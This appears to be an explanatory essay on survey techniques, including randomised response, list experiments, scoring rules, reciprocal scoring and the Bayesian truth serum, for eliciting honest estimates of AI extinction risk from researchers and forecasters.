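Someone who works for an AI company may doubt that an anonymous survey is anonymous. Randomised response protects such people by making some answers random. Suppose the question is whether they put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Each respondent rolls a die that nobody else can see. On a 1 they answer "yes" and on a 6 they answer "no", whatever they think, and on any other number they tell the truth. A "yes" may come from the die, so it doesn't prove that the respondent holds that view.

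The organisers can't interpret any single answer, but they know how often the die forces each one. If π is the share of people who really put the risk at 10% or more, then

share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3)π

π = (share answering "yes" − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

If 40% answer "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 35%.

Dividing by two-thirds also magnifies the random error. To estimate a share of 35% to within 5 points, a direct question needs about 350 answers and this version needs about 830. The protection is also incomplete, because an employer who saw a "yes" in the example could infer a 73% chance that the employee was worried, compared with 35% for employees in general. Forcing more of the answers would protect respondents better but require a larger sample.

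Some respondents may also refuse to answer "yes" when the die roll requires it, in case someone misunderstands. If a tenth of all respondents always answered "no", the share of "yes" answers would drop to 36% and the estimate to 29%.

A list experiment estimates how many respondents hold a sensitive view without asking anyone about it directly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed jobs in the past two years", and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer should stop training more powerful models". If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second group's is 2.25, about 35% agree with the sensitive statement.

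This is easy to understand but inefficient, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, independently of the others, the organisers need about 6,800 people for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. With all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, the margin would be about 8 points. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also reveals their opinion by answering "five".

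Fear of exposure is probably greatest at the frontier companies, which may not have enough researchers for a list experiment. Randomised response looks more feasible, since 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The ESPAI asks about extinction directly. Giving a random half of its respondents a randomised-response version of the question, using a die, would show whether fear or embarrassment affects the answers, provided that people followed the instructions.

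### Paying for accurate forecasts

Hiding people's answers gives them no reason to think harder. For events that the organisers can check, a proper scoring rule does. This is a formula under which people can expect the best score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is one example. If b is the probability a person believes and r is the one they report, their expected score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

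The respondent can't change b(1 − b), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other part, (r − b)², is lowest when the respondent reports honestly, so that r equals b.

Paying for accuracy gives researchers only a weak incentive to report small probabilities honestly. If a survey paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), a researcher who believed 5% and reported 10% would expect to lose only 25 cents. Giving a prize only to the best forecaster can also undermine the incentive, because someone trying to finish first among a thousand people may do better with a few extreme guesses than with honest answers.

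The method doesn't work at all for questions about extinction. Respondents can be paid only if humanity survives, in which case an answer of 0% earns the most. Most respondents to the 100-year version would also be dead before the payment was due. The general version has no time limit, so humanity's survival to any given date wouldn't settle it.

*Collective Revelation* explains that scoring rules depend on an observed outcome, but that predictions of other people's answers can sometimes replace it. Methods that do this differ in which answers people predict and how the organisers use the predictions.

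### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another group and earns more for coming closer to it. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and without bias, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

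They tested this on ten questions about events a few weeks away, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy, and those in the second could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters. The organisers chose the third group's winners by lottery.

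| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Winners drawn by lot | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 |

Errors are given in standard deviations relative to the average of the group whose winners were drawn by lot. The group predicting the panel did about as well as the group predicting the event, and both did better than people with no reason to be accurate. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

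This is good evidence for questions about next month's oil price but much weaker evidence for questions about extinction. Participants in the experiment could expect the superforecasters to be close to the truth, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. A forecaster who thinks the other group is wrong earns more by conforming to it. In the model Karger and colleagues use, the prize has the same effect as social pressure from colleagues. A forecaster who believes 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and gives equal weight to truth and the prize will report 3%.

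The choice of panel could therefore determine the result. In the XPT, a participant trying to match the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 should have answered about 0.4%, and one trying to match the AI experts' estimate should have answered about 3%, regardless of their own beliefs.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may also settle on a number without researching it. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people who earn a prize if they all name the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do careful research, but if they all said zero instead, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. In a survey about AI, the obvious number would be 5%, because it has been in the newspapers. Karger and colleagues show that a single forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this,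 provided everyone believes that careful research leads to the same answer. The XPT's participants had little reason to believe that, because they had failed to persuade each other over four months.

Reciprocal scoring could also discourage people from using inside information. Karger and colleagues point out that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. An unpublished result from an AI company is much harder to find. If each person's chance is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that the whole team will miss it, so an employee who wants the prize should answer as if the result did not exist.

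The XPT has already used rewards of this kind with AI experts, for questions about dates after 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how much different measures would reduce a risk. It may be more useful for judging measures, since forecasters who disagree about the size of a risk could still agree about which measures would help most.

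### Letting a later panel decide

Intersubjective resolution also replaces the event with people's opinions, but the opinions come later, when there is more evidence. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

This wording asks for the probability of a yes-or-no event, that most of the panel will agree. It therefore avoids the main problem with LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, which asked panelists to predict vote shares that Murphy and colleagues initially reported as probabilities. Panelists who trust the majority to judge correctly can answer with their own probability that AGI will exist by 2100, even if they expect a minority to get it wrong.

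The probability that AGI will exist by 2100 differs from the probability that a majority of experts will say it does if the majority could be wrong. Someone who is certain that AGI will exist by then might still answer 80% because experts could keep raising their standards. The definition of AGI is quite specific, but LEAP plans to run only until 2028, so somebody would have to maintain or reassemble the panel for decades to settle the question.

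Panelists could also vote for whatever makes their own forecasts look good. One vote among hundreds hardly matters, but if the whole panel made similar forecasts, its members could be slow to admit they were wrong.

Misunderstanding of the question may be the more immediate problem. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said he answered the question about rapid progress with his own probability instead of a prediction of the vote. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people explain aloud what they think each one means as they take the survey. The same test might have revealed this misunderstanding. Organisers could also ask for both the respondent's own probability and a prediction of the vote, and score only the prediction. People who have just written down their own opinion are less likely to repeat it as their prediction.

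For extinction, LEAP could ask panelists to predict what the panel's median estimate of the risk will be in 2028, and score those predictions within two years. Panelists who expected the later panel to be well informed and unbiased would have reason to give their own current estimate, but those who distrusted the panel would again earn more by conforming to it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum tries to reward honesty without rewarding conformity. Respondents choose an answer to a multiple-choice question and also predict what percentage of people will choose each option. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

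score = log(share who chose it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

Honesty is rewarded because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction from AI is at least 10%. A worried researcher might expect 45% of colleagues to say "yes", while an unworried researcher might expect only 20%. The worried researcher knows that unworried colleagues will predict a lower figure than 45%, and the unworried researcher knows that worried colleagues will predict a higher figure than 20%.

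| | Worried researcher | Unworried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share expected to say "yes" | 45% | 20% |
| Average prediction they expect for "yes" | 35% | 25% |
| Expected score for saying "yes" | log(45/35) = 0.25 | log(20/25) = −0.22 |
| Expected score for saying "no" | log(55/65) = −0.17 | log(80/75) = 0.06 |

Each of them expects a higher score from the honest answer, although the worried researcher expects to be in the minority.

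Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Some participants knew that the third of people with the best truth-serum scores would win $25, while others knew the winners would be random. The first group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items but about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger when the organisers also offered everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, a direct incentive to lie.

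The participants had heard that the truth serum rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so they may have responded to this description instead of the formula. But in another experiment, people who received the payments without any explanation also claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as the survey went on. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath.

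*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* used the method in a larger survey, which asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Steroids of Scientific Competition*, the reward was a charity donation that depended on the truth-serum scores. Psychologists with this incentive admitted to more questionable practices, especially the ones they found hardest to defend. This suggests that the method could work with AI researchers who hide an embarrassing opinion. However, AI researchers can only guess at the risk of extinction, unlike psychologists who know whether they dropped inconvenient data, so the truth serum could make their answers more honest without necessarily making them more accurate.

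Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real respondents probably won't meet all of the method's mathematical assumptions, and that honesty is not the only stable way for a group to answer. In surveys about AI, the assumption that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think could fail badly. Unworried researchers may have read that half of their field fears extinction, while worried ones may feel alone in their departments. If a worried researcher expects 20% to say "yes" but thinks the average prediction will be 35%, the expected score is −0.56 for honestly answering "yes" and 0.21 for dishonestly answering "no".

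The 2023 ESPAI paid all respondents the same amount regardless of their answers. To use the truth serum, AI Impacts would have to ask respondents to predict their colleagues' answers and change the payments. It could first collect the predictions in a pilot with ordinary payments. If worried respondents predicted fewer worried colleagues than unworried respondents did, the truth serum would be the wrong method for that question.
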